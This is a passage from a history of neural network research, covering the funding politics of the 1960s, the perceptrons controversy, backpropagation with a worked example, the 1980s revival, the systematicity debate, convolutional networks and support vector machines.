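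O'Brien blamed the loss of that money on the Mansfield Amendment, a clause in the 1970 defence budget that limited military research funding to projects with a direct military use. The amendment may explain Rosenblatt's lack of funding in his last year or two, but it came too late to explain why he could not get money for a much larger perceptron in the mid-1960s. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to get that money well before Minsky and Papert's book. He thought Rosenblatt's work was too much like traditional science and did not promise large practical benefits.

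Marshall Yovits, who had managed Rosenblatt's ONR funding, thought that a larger machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the time. He also recalled that Rosenblatt never received a security clearance, because he had been involved in a peace movement during the Korean War. Yovits said that ONR was able to work with him anyway, and he didn't claim that the lack of a clearance had cost Rosenblatt a grant elsewhere.

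### How ARPA spent its money

The two camps had shared some of the same funders at first. ONR and the Air Force had paid modest sums for much of the early work of Newell, Simon and Minsky. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), McCarthy and Minsky started MIT's AI project in 1957 based on a spoken agreement with the head of a military-funded laboratory. He gave them "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch", and in return they supervised some of his graduate students.

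Funding for AI grew much larger after ARPA, a US government agency created in 1958, opened an office for computing research in 1962. One of its largest grants went to Project MAC at MIT, which had an annual budget of 2.3 million dollars and spent roughly a third of it on AI. That share, about 770,000 dollars a year, was 15 to 20 times the ONR sum that Denicoff remembered. Olazaran cites an estimate by James Fleck, a historian of the field, that ARPA supplied some 75 percent of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964.

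ARPA based its funding more on people and places than on proposals. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh writes that it supported well-connected groups without formal competitive review or asking them to promise specific results. J.C.R. Licklider, the first director of its computing office, had been on the MIT faculty. He gave MIT a great deal of money, later went back there to run Project MAC, which by then included Minsky's group, and then returned to ARPA for a second term as director. By today's standards this is a glaring conflict of interest, though the same approach to funding also produced early successes in computer networks and graphics.

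It also made it easy for a few people's preferences to set the direction of the field. Licklider had no rule against learning machines, and his office funded some pattern recognition, but researchers needed the right connections to get funding, and Rosenblatt didn't have them. The money also bought computers, which few other groups could afford. SRI's neural network group didn't get one until June 1964, when its project had about a year and a half left.

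Rosen's story about Shakey is the most direct evidence of gatekeeping from this period. He and his colleagues took a year and a half to two years to sell the robot to ARPA. He told Olazaran that it was hard because they had to convince "some of the people who didn't like perceptrons", and perceptrons were their background. Rosen's group had already dropped neural networks by then, but the association still counted against them.

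Denicoff doubted that more money would have saved neural networks. In his experience, a research programme makes 80 or 90 percent of its progress in its first few years, and people who lose their funding always say that one more year would have been enough. A bigger Mark I would indeed have had the same trouble with its second layer. But grants also pay for graduate students, and a student could have found the missing mathematical idea without a large machine. It's hard to say how long ten well-funded groups would have taken to find it.

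### Olazaran's account of the closure

Olazaran tried to explain how theorems about one-layer networks came to count as a verdict on all neural networks. He travelled to the United States in the autumn of 1989 to interview people from both camps, and wrote to others before finishing his thesis in 1991. Many details of the early work were, in his words, "deeply buried", so his interviews are the main record of some of them.

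Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that a controversy closes when one side no longer has the people, money and machines to keep defending its reading of the evidence. In 1969 researchers could still read Minsky and Papert's results as a guide to what the next perceptrons should do, as Block did in his reply. But Widrow and the SRI group were no longer there to argue for that reading, and Rosenblatt was isolated. Symbolic AI had ARPA's support, a growing research programme, and digital computers that got faster and cheaper every year and were much better suited to symbolic programs than to simulating networks. Olazaran adds that the "official" version of the debate, in which Minsky and Papert's book had shown that neural networks must be abandoned, was a product of symbolic AI's rise and its need for legitimacy.

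Others remembered the same order of events. Liu quotes an interview in which Michael Arbib, who worked on models of the brain, said that funding priorities and fashions in computer science departments had already shifted by the time the book came out.

The theory behind the account is too restrictive because it doesn't allow technical superiority to decide a controversy. Widrow told Olazaran that he left because his filters worked and his multilayer networks didn't. Olazaran himself writes that backpropagation finally reopened the controversy in the 1980s, so the earlier lack of a training method that worked could surely have helped to close it.

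The timing of Olazaran's interviews is also a weakness. He conducted them some twenty years after the events and shortly after the revival, when Minsky had reason to play down the harm his book had done and former neural network researchers could point to backpropagation as the one thing they had lacked. But Nilsson's 1965 book shows that the researchers didn't invent this explanation afterwards.

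### How the verdict reached the next generation

Symbolic AI researchers had a principled reason for neglecting learning. Minsky wrote in 1968 that he and his colleagues had agreed to set aside the problem of acquiring knowledge until they better understood how to represent it. In 1973 the organisers of the field's main international conference went further and decided not to accept papers on pattern recognition, a subject where many researchers on trainable machines had taken refuge.

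In 1976, Newell and Simon proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that a system that manipulates symbols has the "necessary and sufficient means" for general intelligence. "Sufficient" means that a large enough symbol system can be made intelligent. "Necessary" is the stronger claim, because it implies that any intelligent machine, including a neural network, would turn out on analysis to be a symbol system.

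Newell and Simon supported this with working programs and psychological experiments, but they also cited "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" about how intelligence might work. That absence is weak evidence, because a lack of rivals supports a theory only if rivals would probably have appeared if it were wrong. When one agency pays for three-quarters of a field and gives most of the money to laboratories that favour one approach, serious rivals will be scarce whether or not that approach is right.

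Students learned the result from textbooks. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh counts seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977. All eight authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford, three had written their doctorates under Minsky, and four were working at SRI. The most widely used textbook was by Patrick Winston (1977), who ran MIT's AI laboratory. Although he specialised in machine learning and computer vision, he never mentioned connectionism. Nilsson, who had worked on Minos for years, published a textbook of symbolic AI in 1980.

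Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook covered neural networks in two sentences. She wrote that of the many attempts to build learning programs from a random network, "none of them have met with any degree of success", and that she would therefore not discuss the approach further. Nilsson had said in 1965 that nobody knew an efficient way to train two layers, which told readers what would have to change for neural networks to deserve another look. By 1983 someone had found a training method, but Rich told students only that the approach had failed, which gave them little reason to look for one.

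### The people who carried on

Paul Werbos worked out backpropagation for networks in the early 1970s as a doctoral student at Harvard. By his own account, which Liu quotes, his committee first wanted more theorems and later told him that the idea was too simple for a Harvard doctorate. He asked Minsky for support. Minsky answered that everybody knew a neuron put out only ones and zeros, and that nobody would believe two non-biologists who said otherwise. But the method needed units whose output varied smoothly. Werbos lost his funding and lived for a few months on soybean soup and chicken necks. He got his doctorate in 1974 with a thesis that included the method, but few people noticed it.

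Minsky later confirmed to Olazaran that he had known of Werbos's idea. He considered it trivial and impractical, because it learned slowly and couldn't learn anything difficult. An experiment could have tested his judgement of how well the method would perform. His objection had some substance, given how slow computers were, but he had become confident enough in the general verdict not to need the experiment.

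Stephen Grossberg taught from 1967 to 1975 at MIT, where Minsky and Papert also worked, and later complained of their "intellectual indifference and political hostility" to his work. In 1976, he showed that a network that sorts unlabelled inputs into categories can keep overwriting what it has learned, and he proposed a feedback mechanism to prevent this.

Much of the other work took place outside the United States. In Japan, Kunihiko Fukushima published a multilayer network for extracting visual features in 1969, whose connections he designed by hand. Shun-ichi Amari showed mathematically in 1972 how a network with feedback could store patterns as stable states and recall them despite noise. In Finland, Teuvo Kohonen published a method in 1982 by which a sheet of units organises itself, without labelled examples, so that neighbouring units respond to similar inputs.

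Researchers like these mostly presented their work as neuroscience, psychology or engineering, so American AI researchers could easily miss it. The verdict was less complete in Europe. The mathematician James Lighthill's 1973 review of AI for the British government's science funders covered computer models of the brain as fully as symbolic AI. Newell and Simon were therefore wrong if they meant that nobody was working on an alternative. Their case was better on whether any alternative could yet match symbolic programs, because none of these networks could prove a theorem or hold a simple conversation about blocks.

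### A decline in a growing field

Haigh argues that AI as a whole did not decline in the 1970s, although a common explanation for the quiet years is an AI "winter" in which funders lost patience and researchers drifted away. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which grew from 1,241 in 1973, about twice the 1969 figure, to 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The ACM's total membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also finds that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books through the 1970s.

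Joining an interest group takes little commitment, so these figures don't measure how much research money was available. Haigh concedes that the few laboratories that depended on ARPA may have suffered when Congress tightened the rules on military research in 1973. But the figures make it hard to treat the decline of neural networks as part of a general slump, because interest in AI nearly tripled in five years and hardly any of the newcomers in the United States took up neural networks.

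Rosenblatt had promised too much, but so had Simon, who declared in 1960 that machines would be able to do any job in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". By 1985 that deadline had passed, yet symbolic AI was booming commercially, so broken promises don't explain why the two approaches fared differently either. Symbolic AI researchers could at least show sponsors programs that did something new each year, while the neural network groups had been stuck on the same training problem since the early 1960s.

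The field's growth also changed who held the negative view of neural networks. If SIGART had about 620 members in 1969, at least four-fifths of its 1978 members had joined after *Perceptrons* came out. Some had surely worked on AI before joining, but most were probably too new to the field to have built a perceptron or watched one fail. They learned about neural networks largely from teachers and textbooks, and the textbooks no longer explained why perceptrons had failed.

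## The revival of the 1980s and the objections to it

Backpropagation, the training method that the neural network groups of the 1960s had failed to find, uses only elementary calculus. It requires units whose output varies smoothly, so its users replaced the threshold with a curve that rises gradually from 0 to 1.

### Backpropagation on one hidden unit

The usual curve was the sigmoid, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is the unit's weighted sum. The curve's slope is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so a program can compute the slope directly from the unit's output.

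Take a network with one input $x$, one hidden unit with output $h$ and one output unit with output $o$. The weight from input to hidden unit is $w = 0.5$, and the weight from hidden unit to output is $v = 2$. The trainer shows it $x = 1$ and wants the answer $t = 0$. In the forward pass, the program computes each unit's output in turn, and then the error:

$$h = \sigma(0.5 \times 1) = 0.622, \qquad o = \sigma(2 \times 0.622) = 0.776, \qquad E = \tfrac12 (o-t)^2 = 0.301.$$

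The program now needs to know how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. A change in $v$ alters the output unit's sum, which alters its output, which alters the error. By the chain rule of calculus, the overall slope is the product of the slopes along the way:

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial v} = (o-t)\cdot o(1-o)\cdot h = 0.776 \times 0.174 \times 0.622 = 0.084.$$

A change in $w$ has further to travel, because it reaches the output only through the hidden unit and the weight $v$:

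$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w} = (o-t)\cdot o(1-o)\cdot v \cdot h(1-h)\cdot x = 0.776 \times 0.174 \times 2 \times 0.235 \times 1 = 0.063.$$

The first two factors are the same in both lines. The program computes them once at the output and passes the result back through $v$ to the hidden unit, which gives the method its name. Both slopes are positive, so both weights should decrease. With a step size of 1, $v$ drops to 1.916 and $w$ to 0.437. A second forward pass gives an output of 0.762 and an error of 0.290, a small improvement. Training repeats these steps thousands of times.

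A hidden unit that feeds several output units gets an error signal from each, multiplied by the connecting weight, and adds these signals together. In a deeper network, the program repeats this layer by layer. Changing each weight separately and rerunning the network to measure the effect would instead take 18,001 runs for 18,000 weights. The mathematician Philip Wolfe observed in 1982 that computing a function together with all its slopes usually takes only about 1.5 times as much work as computing the function alone.

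### Earlier inventors

Rosenblatt coined the name backpropagation in his 1962 book, where he described a "back-propagating error correction procedure". His units had hard thresholds, so he had no slopes to pass back and used rules of thumb instead. Control engineers came closer to the modern method when they looked for the best way to steer a system over time by working backwards from the final result to the effect of each earlier decision. Yann LeCun, who found a form of backpropagation for networks in 1985, later wrote that one could credit the control theorist Lev Pontryagin, among others, with discovering it in the 1950s.

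Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, set out the general method in his 1970 master's thesis. According to Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, the idea came to him in a Copenhagen park. He wanted to know how rounding errors affect the result of a long calculation, which depends on how much the result changes when an earlier number changes slightly. He did not publish the work in English until 1976, and he did not promote it as an efficient way to compute slopes. It got little response until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. Griewank thinks a chemical engineer named Ostrowski had found the method about five years before Linnainmaa. *Who invented backpropagation?* adds that Dreyfus used it in 1973 to adjust the parameters of control systems.

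Unlike them, Werbos had wanted to use the method in neural networks from the start. He told Olazaran that he tried again in 1981, showing a flow chart of it to Charles Smith, a mathematician at MIT. By his account, Smith called the idea workable but said that Werbos, a civil servant, was not the right person to pursue it. Smith then moved to a foundation that helped fund the work of Rumelhart's group. Werbos believes that word of his idea reached the group. Rumelhart firmly denied this and said he had never heard of Werbos until well after the group had published.

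Liu's *backstory of backpropagation* credits Linnainmaa with "priority but no paternity" and Rumelhart with the reverse, because it was Rumelhart's version that others took up. Hinton has never disputed that others came first. "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation," he wrote in a reply that Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reproduces.

Since people in several fields found backpropagation independently, it can't have been especially hard to find. Papert told Olazaran that everybody had always known about hill-climbing, and that anyone who had wanted to work on backpropagation in the 1960s or 1970s clearly "wouldn't have gotten much funding". He was trying to play down the discovery, but his remark is good evidence of gatekeeping because he was a critic of neural networks. A lack of grants can't be the whole explanation, however, since by his own account the experiments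 of 1986 needed little money.

### Hopfield's network

The first new result to attract many outsiders came from physics. In 1982 John Hopfield, a physicist at Caltech, published a paper on a network that works as a memory. Every unit is connected to every other, with the same weight in both directions. Each unit is in one of two states, here written as +1 and −1, and it switches to match the sign of its weighted sum. Hopfield showed that the network has a quantity that behaves like the energy of a physical system:

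$$E = -\tfrac12 \sum_{i \ne j} w_{ij}\, s_i s_j.$$

When unit $i$ changes its state by $\Delta s_i$, the energy changes by $-\Delta s_i \sum_j w_{ij}s_j$. Since $\Delta s_i$ always has the same sign as the sum, the energy cannot rise. The network must eventually settle in one state because it has finitely many.

To store a pattern, the designer gives each pair of units a weight of +1 if their states in the pattern match and −1 if they differ. Suppose a network of 100 units stores one pattern and then starts from a damaged copy with ten units wrong. At least 89 of the other 99 units push each unit towards its stored value, so the network restores the whole pattern. To store several patterns, the designer adds their weights together. In Hopfield's simulations, recall broke down at around 15 patterns per 100 units.

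Amari had described a similar memory ten years earlier, but Hopfield described his in the language of physics, so physicists could apply mathematics they already knew. They also had not learned from AI textbooks that networks were a failure. Olazaran reports a 1990 survey of 700 neural network researchers in which the largest group, 34 percent, came from electrical engineering, 19 percent came from the physical sciences and 18 percent came from computer science.

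Hopfield's network had no hidden units. David Ackley, Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski added them in 1985 in the Boltzmann machine, which used random noise to help the network escape poor solutions. It provided a working method for training hidden units, which had long been a problem, but it was slow, and backpropagation soon overtook it.

### Why the 1986 publications spread

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published a short paper in *Nature* and a longer chapter in *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume work edited by Rumelhart, James McClelland and their research group. They showed that hidden units could learn useful features on their own. In the *Nature* paper, they trained a network on 100 of 104 facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian. Its hidden units came to represent a person's generation and branch of the family, although the input identified each person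 only by a separate unit. The network then completed the four remaining facts correctly.

The two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing* also gave psychologists a theory of the mind in which memory and language could come from networks instead of rules. They taught readers a training method and gave examples of its use, whereas Linnainmaa's work had taught readers about rounding errors. A third volume, in 1988, came with programs on floppy disks so that readers could try the models themselves.

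The long chapter answered Minsky and Papert directly. Rumelhart and his co-authors admitted that hill-climbing can get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves even though a better one exists. But they reported that this rarely mattered in their experiments. Those experiments used the toy problems that Minsky and Papert complained of, and testing larger problems was the obvious way to find out more.

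One of the first was NETtalk, which Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built in 1986 to read English aloud. It took seven letters at a time as input and output a sound for the middle one, using 80 hidden units and about 18,000 weights. According to Olazaran, it reached 95 percent accuracy on the 1,024 words it trained on and 78 percent on a new passage. The result was promising, but DECtalk, a commercial program of hand-written rules, still did better. Enthusiasts pointed out that NETtalk had taken a summer to develop and DECtalk about 15 years. Dennis Klatt, whose research DECtalk was based on, answered that the comparable part had taken only three years, though that was still much longer than NETtalk took.

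### The rush of 1987 and the founding of NIPS

In April 1986, 160 people attended a neural network workshop in Snowbird, Utah, where the organisers had to turn away qualified applicants. Widrow came after some twenty years away from the subject, and nobody recognised him until a speaker mentioned his 1963 work and he raised his hand. He told Olazaran that some of the papers made sense and some didn't, but "no-one was being terribly critical".

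Researchers at Snowbird proposed a larger, open meeting for people who studied brains and people who built artificial networks. It became NIPS, which first met in Denver on November 8–12, 1987, with about 750 people. A conference in San Diego that June had drawn 1,500 to 2,000, depending on the account.

Three-quarters of the researchers in the 1990 survey had entered the field in 1984 or later. Many must have joined before anyone had shown that backpropagation worked on large problems. This is weak evidence of herding, since success on small problems is a good reason to try a new method on bigger ones. But it suggests researchers could follow a fashion into neural networks as easily as out of them. Tomaso Poggio, a vision researcher at MIT, joked that a virus of uncritical enthusiasm infected brain scientists every twenty years. He thought there was a good chance the new networks would "go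 the way of perceptrons".

### The DARPA study

The rush caught the attention of DARPA, as ARPA had been called since 1972. The agency commissioned a study, directed by Widrow, that ran from October 1987 to February 1988. The study's panels heard about 250 presentations, including one by Minsky titled "Progress in Neural Networks?". The physicist Richard Feynman asked the panels what neural networks were good for, how they knew, and how well other techniques could do the same job.

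MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) is cautious about the field. Its panels looked at 77 applications, many of them redundant, and chose 11 as typical of the state of the art. They found the variety impressive but the scale disappointing, and warned that too little was known about how training time would grow on real problems. Computers could simulate about ten million connections per second, while the panels estimated a billion for a fly. They wrote that without better hardware the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness".

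Many of the panel members were neural network researchers, although Poggio also had a place. Yet in 1988 even this group thought it "highly unlikely" that networks would replace the established ways of processing information, and expected them to find a niche instead.

Jasper Lupo, the DARPA official who had commissioned the study, was more excited. That July, according to Olazaran, he told a conference that the technology was more important than the atom bomb. The study had led to a proposal for an eight-year, 390-million-dollar programme. DARPA approved 33 million dollars over 28 months, which was about 14 million a year rather than the proposed 49 million. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* announced the programme as a "seed grant".

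DARPA's deputy director of research, Fields, called the programme a gamble on the belief that "large neural nets on large problems will show large performance", and admitted that the theory was not good enough to support this. The belief later proved right, but at a scale that no computer of 1988 could have tested. One of the programme's three goals was to compare neural networks with symbolic AI and other methods on tasks such as recognising continuous speech, the kind of comparison that could have corrected a mistaken verdict. Most of the other large American funding agencies had started neural network programmes by 1989.

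### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn accepted that networks could learn things, but argued in a 1988 paper that networks could not explain how people think.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument starts from the systematicity of thought. For example, anyone who can think that Mary loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Mary. The symbolic view explains this easily, because both thoughts consist of the same three symbols in a different arrangement, and whatever builds one can build the other. In a network, units can only excite or inhibit one another. A designer can connect a unit for "Mary loves Paul" without including any way to represent the reverse. They concluded that nothing about networks prevents "minds that are arbitrarily unsystematic", although no such minds seem to exist.

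Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated that connectionists might answer by building a network whose states do have parts that can be rearranged. They argued that such a network would merely run a symbol system on unusual hardware, and that psychologists would learn nothing new about thought from it. They thought the case against connectionism had been conclusive decades earlier and that "nothing of any importance has happened to change the situation".

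Paul Smolensky, a member of Rumelhart's group, replied that networks could have structured states without containing symbols. He represented a thought as a pattern of activity across many units, that is, as a vector. In one version of his scheme, each role and each person has a vector, and the network multiplies them in pairs and adds the results:

$$\text{Mary loves Paul} = \text{Mary} \otimes \text{lover} + \text{Paul} \otimes \text{loved}.$$

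Here $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. Swapping the two people gives a different sum, even though the vectors used are the same, and a further multiplication can recover who fills which role. Smolensky also thought that the parts could vary with context. Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee leaves a pattern for coffee as it appears in a cup, which may differ from the pattern for coffee in a jar. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the parts of such a vector are not really present in it the way symbols are present in a sentence, so they cannot explain what the system does.

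Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford attacked the other half of the argument in 1990. They argued that if the hardware affects how people think, then a theory of the hardware is part of psychology. Rumelhart and McClelland had made much the same point in 1985 in reply to an earlier critic, Donald Broadbent. They said that two systems may compute the same thing but differ in how long they take and how they perform under a heavy load, and that psychologists study such differences.

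Fodor and Pylyshyn had a point that many networks of the 1980s were unsystematic. But they wanted networks to guarantee systematicity, which symbols don't do either. Symbols make it easy, but a programmer can still write symbolic rules that accept "Mary loves Paul" and reject "Paul loves Mary." Their argument was also about psychology, and it gave AI researchers little reason to stop building networks. Even if it was correct, an engineer could still build an intelligent machine out of a network, since Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network could implement a symbol system.

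### Systematicity in recent networks

Much larger networks have since made the question easier to test. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) taught people and a network a few invented words and asked them to interpret new combinations. The network had practised on many similar puzzles in which the meanings of the words kept changing. It did about as well as the people and made similar mistakes, but it failed when the answers had to be longer than any it had practised.

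*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) reported a failure close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's example. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. Language models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so the weakness was in recalling facts from training rather than in understanding a sentence in both directions.

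In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models short texts about who lived where and found that the models internally marked each person and the matching place with related vectors. When the researchers swapped these vectors, the models swapped their answers. This is fairly close to what Smolensky had proposed, although nobody had designed it into the models. By July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind could solve five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language, which requires keeping track of what each symbol stands for through a long argument.

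Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that networks aren't inherently systematic. A network has to learn systematicity, and may learn it unevenly. But training has produced far more of it than their paper gave readers reason to expect. Philosophers can still argue over whether a network with such tags merely implements a symbol system.

### The universal approximation theorem

In 1989, George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved that one hidden layer is enough to approximate any continuous function. More exactly, for any continuous function $f$ on a bounded, closed range of inputs and any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there are a number $N$ of hidden units and a choice of weights such that

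$$\left| f(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j) \right| < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ in that range.}$$

The case of a single input shows why. A sigmoid with a very large weight is almost a step function. A step up and a step down slightly further along combine to make a narrow block, and enough blocks of the right heights, placed side by side, can approximate any continuous curve.

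The universal approximation theorem refuted any remaining belief that Minsky and Papert had proved multilayer networks too weak. Some researchers also took it as a reason not to build deep networks, since one hidden layer with enough units could already approximate any continuous function. Extra layers made training harder, partly because the slope of a sigmoid is never more than a quarter, so the error signal tends to shrink at every layer it passes back through.

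But the theorem puts no useful limit on $N$. One example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 as the input goes from 1/2 to 1. Two hidden units can compute it if each outputs zero up to some threshold and then rises in a straight line. Feeding the result into another copy of the function doubles the number of straight pieces in the curve, and so does each further copy. Twenty layers, with 40 such units in all, produce 1,048,576 pieces. In a network with one hidden layer, each such unit adds at most one bend, so the same curve takes more than a million units. Matus Telgarsky proved results of this kind in the mid-2010s, when deep networks were already successful.

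The theorem also doesn't show that training will find the right weights, or that the network will do well on examples outside its training data. Minsky and Papert's earlier complaint of "vacuous generality" is a good objection to using this theorem as an argument against deep networks, though it was a poor reason to give up on multilayer networks.

### Neural networks in AI teaching by 1995

The revival happened mostly outside the departments that had led symbolic AI, according to *Communications of the ACM*. Rumelhart went to Stanford, but as a psychologist. Hinton was at Carnegie Mellon when the *Nature* paper appeared and soon left for Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' work on missile defence.

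AI research had become more varied by then. The market for expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, had collapsed, and researchers were turning to robots, simulated evolution and above all probability. In 1988 Judea Pearl published an influential book on a different kind of network, in which each link stands for a probabilistic relation between two named facts. A person could follow the reasoning of such a system, but it was hard to follow a neural network's reasoning from its weights.

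Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which quickly became the standard textbook, emphasized probabilistic methods. It devoted one of its 27 chapters to neural networks, which Rich's textbook had covered in two sentences twelve years earlier.

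## Convolutional networks and support vector machines, 1989–2006

As textbooks were starting to include a chapter on neural networks, one research group at AT&T's Bell Laboratories in New Jersey produced both the strongest evidence for them and the method that displaced them, the support vector machine. Larry Jackel ran the group. Yann LeCun joined it in October 1988 and built networks that read handwriting. His colleagues Vladimir Vapnik, Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Corinna Cortes developed the support vector machine.

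### The digit reader

LeCun arrived with a network simulator he had started in Paris with a student, Léon Bottou, and finished as a postdoc with Hinton in Toronto. Jackel's group had a big computer and several thousand digits cut from zip codes on real mail. LeCun told Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the field's history, that within two months he was beating everyone else's results on those digits.

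His design fixed a weakness of ordinary multilayer networks, in which every hidden unit has its own weight for every pixel. Such a network can learn to spot the end of a pen stroke in the top left corner and still know nothing about strokes in the bottom right. A convolutional network uses the same small set of weights at every position. With pixels $x$, a 5 by 5 block of weights $w$, a constant $c$ and a smooth curve $f$ like the sigmoid, the unit in row $i$ and column $j$ puts out

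$$h_{ij} = f\Bigl(c + \sum_{a=0}^{4}\sum_{b=0}^{4} w_{ab}\, x_{i+a,\,j+b}\Bigr).$$

The grid of outputs, called a feature map, marks where in the image the pattern in $w$ occurs. If the digit moves one pixel to the right, so does the map. Backpropagation needs only one change. After finding the slope for each connection as usual, the program adds up the slopes of all the connections that share a weight.

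In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (1989), Le Cun, Boser and colleagues presented a network whose first layer had four feature maps. The 576 units in each map shared 26 weights, so the layer had 2,304 units but only 104 weights. If each unit had used its own weight for each of the image's 256 pixels, the layer would have needed about 590,000. The second layer averaged the first layer's outputs in blocks of four, so that the exact position of a stroke mattered less. Two more layers repeated this scheme with twelve maps, and ten output units gave the answer. The whole network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 separate weights.

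Thirty training passes through 7,291 handwritten digits and 2,549 printed ones took three days on a workstation. The network misclassified 3.4 percent of new digits. All the errors were on handwritten digits, for which the error rate was about 4.6 percent. Le Cun and colleagues traced half of the errors to software that had separated the digits badly at an earlier stage, and another quarter to wrong labels in the test set.

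Minsky and Papert had complained in 1988 that backpropagation worked only on toy problems. Recognizing ten digits in tiny images was still a modest task, but it was useful to the post office. The group reported that training had scaled up far better than experiments on small artificial problems would suggest.

### Reading cheques

A cheque is harder to read than a single digit because the machine must also find where one digit ends and the next begins. The Bell Labs system tried many cuts, ran a convolutional network on each piece, and chose the most plausible sequence. LeCun, Bottou, Yoshua Bengio and Patrick Haffner worked out how to train this chain at once, so that an error in the final reading adjusted the weights of the digit recogniser.

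After field trials, the technology went into NCR's commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996, according to Communications of the ACM. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) gives the volume as several million cheques a day in its summary but millions a month in its introduction. Even at the lower figure, banks were relying on a multilayer network to read cheques while machine-learning researchers were losing interest in the method. Hinton cites credit card fraud detection as another practical use from the period in *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture from his 2012 online course.

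AT&T's break-up in 1996 divided the team despite its success. The researchers stayed with AT&T, the engineers who built the products went to another company, and the patents on convolutional networks went to NCR, where, according to LeCun, nobody knew what a convolutional network was. LeCun spent about five years on compressing scanned documents before returning to neural networks in 2002. He remembers that the change of subject was easier because the field had already lost interest in neural networks. The break-up itself had nothing to do with opinions of neural networks, and it would have cut the team off from its customers even if the field had stayed interested.

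### The widest gap

Guyon (2016), in *Data Mining History*, begins her account of the support vector machine in Paris in 1989, when she compared neural networks with kernel methods, an older family of techniques. The invention came in 1991 at Bell Labs, when Boser decided to program an algorithm by Vapnik, who had worked out its basic idea in Moscow in the 1960s.

Suppose a flat boundary can separate two classes of examples. Usually many boundaries can, and Rosenblatt's training rule stops at the first one it reaches. Vapnik's algorithm looks for the one that leaves the widest gap. Give each example $x_i$ a label $y_i$ of +1 or −1, and write the boundary as $w \cdot x + b = 0$. We can scale $w$ and $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is exactly +1 or −1 at the examples closest to the boundary. These examples then lie at a distance of $1/\lVert w \rVert$ from it, and the gap is $2/\lVert w \rVert$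 wide. The widest gap therefore comes from the shortest $w$:

$$\text{minimise } \tfrac12 \lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w \cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The examples at the edge of the gap are the support vectors. Removing any other example would not move the boundary. In 1995, Cortes and Vapnik published a version for classes that overlap. It lets some examples fall on the wrong side, with a penalty for each.

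Few interesting problems have a flat boundary, and this is where the kernel trick comes in. The best $w$ is always a weighted sum of the support vectors, so the machine classifies a new example $x$ by the sign of

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, (x_i \cdot x) + b,$$

where the $\alpha_i$ are the numbers that training finds. The examples appear only in dot products. Now suppose that we would rather use products of inputs than the inputs themselves. With two inputs, we could replace $x$ by $\varphi(x) = (x_1^2,\ \sqrt2\,x_1x_2,\ x_2^2)$. Multiplying out shows that

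$$\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(z) = (x \cdot z)^2,$$

so the program can square the ordinary dot product and never compute the new features at all. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 16 billion products of four pixels. Raising a dot product to the fourth power has the same effect as using all of them, and takes fewer than 800 multiplications.

For example, if we write the inputs to exclusive-or as +1 and −1, the middle feature $\sqrt2\,x_1x_2$ is $-\sqrt2$ when the inputs differ and $+\sqrt2$ when they match. A flat boundary halfway between these values separates the two cases, with a gap of $2\sqrt2$.

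All of these features are fixed in advance, and training adjusts only one layer of weights. For this reason, Hinton calls the support vector machine a clever reincarnation of the perceptron. On black-and-white images, a support vector machine that uses the $d$-th power is exactly a perceptron of order $d$, because each of its features depends on at most $d$ pixels. Minsky and Papert's theorems therefore apply to it in full. With the fourth power, for example, it cannot compute the parity of five points. These theorems had helped to discredit neural networks, but they did not slow the spread of support vector machines.

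### Convexity and guarantees

Finding the boundary with the widest gap is a convex problem. The quantity to minimise is bowl-shaped and the set of allowed solutions has no dents, so a program that keeps going downhill reaches the best solution. Two people who use the same data and settings get the same boundary. With a neural network, the result also depends on its random starting weights, the step size and the order of the examples.

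Support vector machines also came with guarantees about their accuracy on new examples, one of which has a short proof. The machine is trained on all the examples but one, then tested on the one left out. If that example wasn't a support vector, leaving it out doesn't change the trained machine, which still classifies it correctly. Repeating this for every example therefore produces no more mistakes than there are support vectors. If about 200 of 10,000 examples are typically support vectors, the expected error rate on new examples is at most about 2 percent.

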